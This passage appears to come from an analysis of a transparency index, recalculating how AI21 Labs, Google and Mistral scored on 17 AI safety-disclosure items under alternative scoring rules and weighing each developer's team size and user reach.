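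Google may have had the more thorough outside testing. Its testers could turn off the safety filters, designed their own methods and wrote their reports independently. They also handed over their prompts and raw data. Google paid them for their time, and a government body tested the model as well. But Google does not name any of these organisations, so readers cannot ask them to confirm the account. Both companies scored zero on the item about testing before release, although AI21 Labs disclosed who did its testing and Google disclosed much of how its testing was done.

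Google's three points in the middle row are for its bug bounty, its process for reporting flaws and its handling of security reports. The bounty has run since 2010 and now covers AI products. Anyone can see that the bounty exists, but not whether Google fixes the flaws people report.

Jamba is free to download, and its large version runs on eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A university could rent the processors and test how the model responds to dangerous requests.

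For Mistral, between none and all four of its points may have outside support.

### Step 5: Add size and reach

AI21 Labs gives an unusually detailed breakdown of its 60-person model team: 31 people work on training, 13 on running the model for customers, eight on data and eight on evaluation. Google gave no comparable number. Mistral AI says it hired its 100th employee on 30 September 2024. It has probably grown a great deal since. A year later investors valued it at €11.7 billion, according to Sacra's investor profile, *Mistral*.

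Training compute is even harder to compare. Wan and colleagues note that in 2024 AI21 Labs reported using 6 × 10^23 calculations to train its flagship model, about a seventeenth of the EU threshold for systemic risk. AI21 gave no figure for Jamba 1.6, and neither Google nor Mistral disclosed one for the models compared here.

The three developers differ more clearly in reach. In 2025, Google reported over 400 million monthly users of its Gemini app and more than seven million developers building with its models. AI21 Labs reported "tens of millions" of Wordtune users. Mistral has said only that it has fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

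Monitoring after release matters more for a developer with more users. If one user in a million tried to use a model for serious harm each month, Google would face 400 cases a month, while a developer with 20 million users would face 20. Leaving out information on how it handles misuse is therefore a more serious gap for Google than it would be for AI21 Labs. The same applies to leaving out a summary of user feedback, since a problem that affects one user in 100,000 would reach thousands of people at Google.

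Other items depend less on the number of users. Testing for risks before release matters for developers of every size, and even more for a model like Jamba, because AI21 Labs cannot recall downloaded copies. Protection against theft matters most for powerful models that developers keep closed.

One way to reflect reach is to count the seven monitoring items twice for all three developers, for a maximum of 24 points. AI21 Labs then scores 16, Google 9 and Mistral between 4 and 8. But AI21 Labs earned three of its five monitoring points (before doubling) by saying that it lacked the measure. If such answers earn no credit on any item, AI21 Labs and Google both score 9.

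### Step 6: Recalculate under other rules

The published scores depend on choices that another careful assessor might have made differently. Each row changes one or two of them and keeps all 17 items:

| Rule | AI21 Labs | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| No point for saying that a measure is absent | 7 | 6 | 0 to 4 |
| Only what a searcher could find without the company's index report | 6 to 9 | 6 | 4 |
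| Both of these rules | 5 | 6 | 0 to 4 |
| Half a point for part of a required answer | 12.5 | 8 | 4 to 10.5 |

The second row is better for a reader who wants to know which measures exist. The third row treats Google and AI21 Labs more like Mistral. It removes AI21 Labs' two points for incident handling and perhaps the points for its three admissions about monitoring, so AI21 Labs' score ranges from 6 to 9. When both rules apply, Google moves ahead by one point.

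The last row gives half points where a company supplied some of what an item requires. Google gains four half points, for its results on four of ten risks, its description of the terms of outside testing, its form for reporting misuse and its feedback channels. AI21 Labs gains three, for naming its testers, naming the OECD as an organisation it works with and describing its feedback channels. Mistral would reach 10.5 only if it had partly answered every item it missed, which is unlikely.

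Deleting the four "says none" items has a different effect from refusing credit for them. If they were deleted, AI21 Labs would have 7 of the remaining 13 points and Google only 3, because Google has three of the four measures and would lose its points for them. An assessor who objects to rewarding the absence of a measure should therefore change how these items are scored rather than delete them.

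AI21 Labs scores higher than Mistral under all of these rules, while the order of AI21 Labs and Google is not consistent. Google usually scores higher than Mistral, but their ranges overlap in the last row and when the four items are left out.

### Profiles instead of a rank

| | AI21 Labs | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Jamba 1.6 | Gemini 2.5 | Mistral Medium 3 |
| Safety items disclosed, as published | 11 of 17 | 6 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
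| Range under the five rules | 5 to 12.5 | 6 to 8 | 0 to 10.5 |
| Who compiled the evidence | The company | The company | The index team |
| Items missed although the work was done | 3 | 7 | Unknown |
| Points with published support from an outside tester | 2 | 0 | 0 to 4 |
| Reach in 2025 | Tens of millions of Wordtune users | Over 400 million monthly app users | Under 45 million monthly EU users |

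The ranges cover only the scoring rules tried here. A report written by Mistral itself could have taken its score above them.

AI21 Labs disclosed more of these items than Google or Mistral did in mid-2025, but four of its 11 points were for saying that it did not have the measure in question. Google described more measures for receiving reports of flaws, while AI21 Labs was more open about who tested its model.

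The table does not show that AI21 Labs is safer. Google had a bug bounty and a process for reporting flaws, and AI21 Labs had neither. Google's unnamed testers may also have examined Gemini more closely than anyone examined Jamba. Mistral's low score does not show that its safeguards are weak, because nobody has Mistral's own answers to the 17 questions. The smallest model team disclosed the most and another young company disclosed the least, so these three cases give no reason to adjust scores for size.
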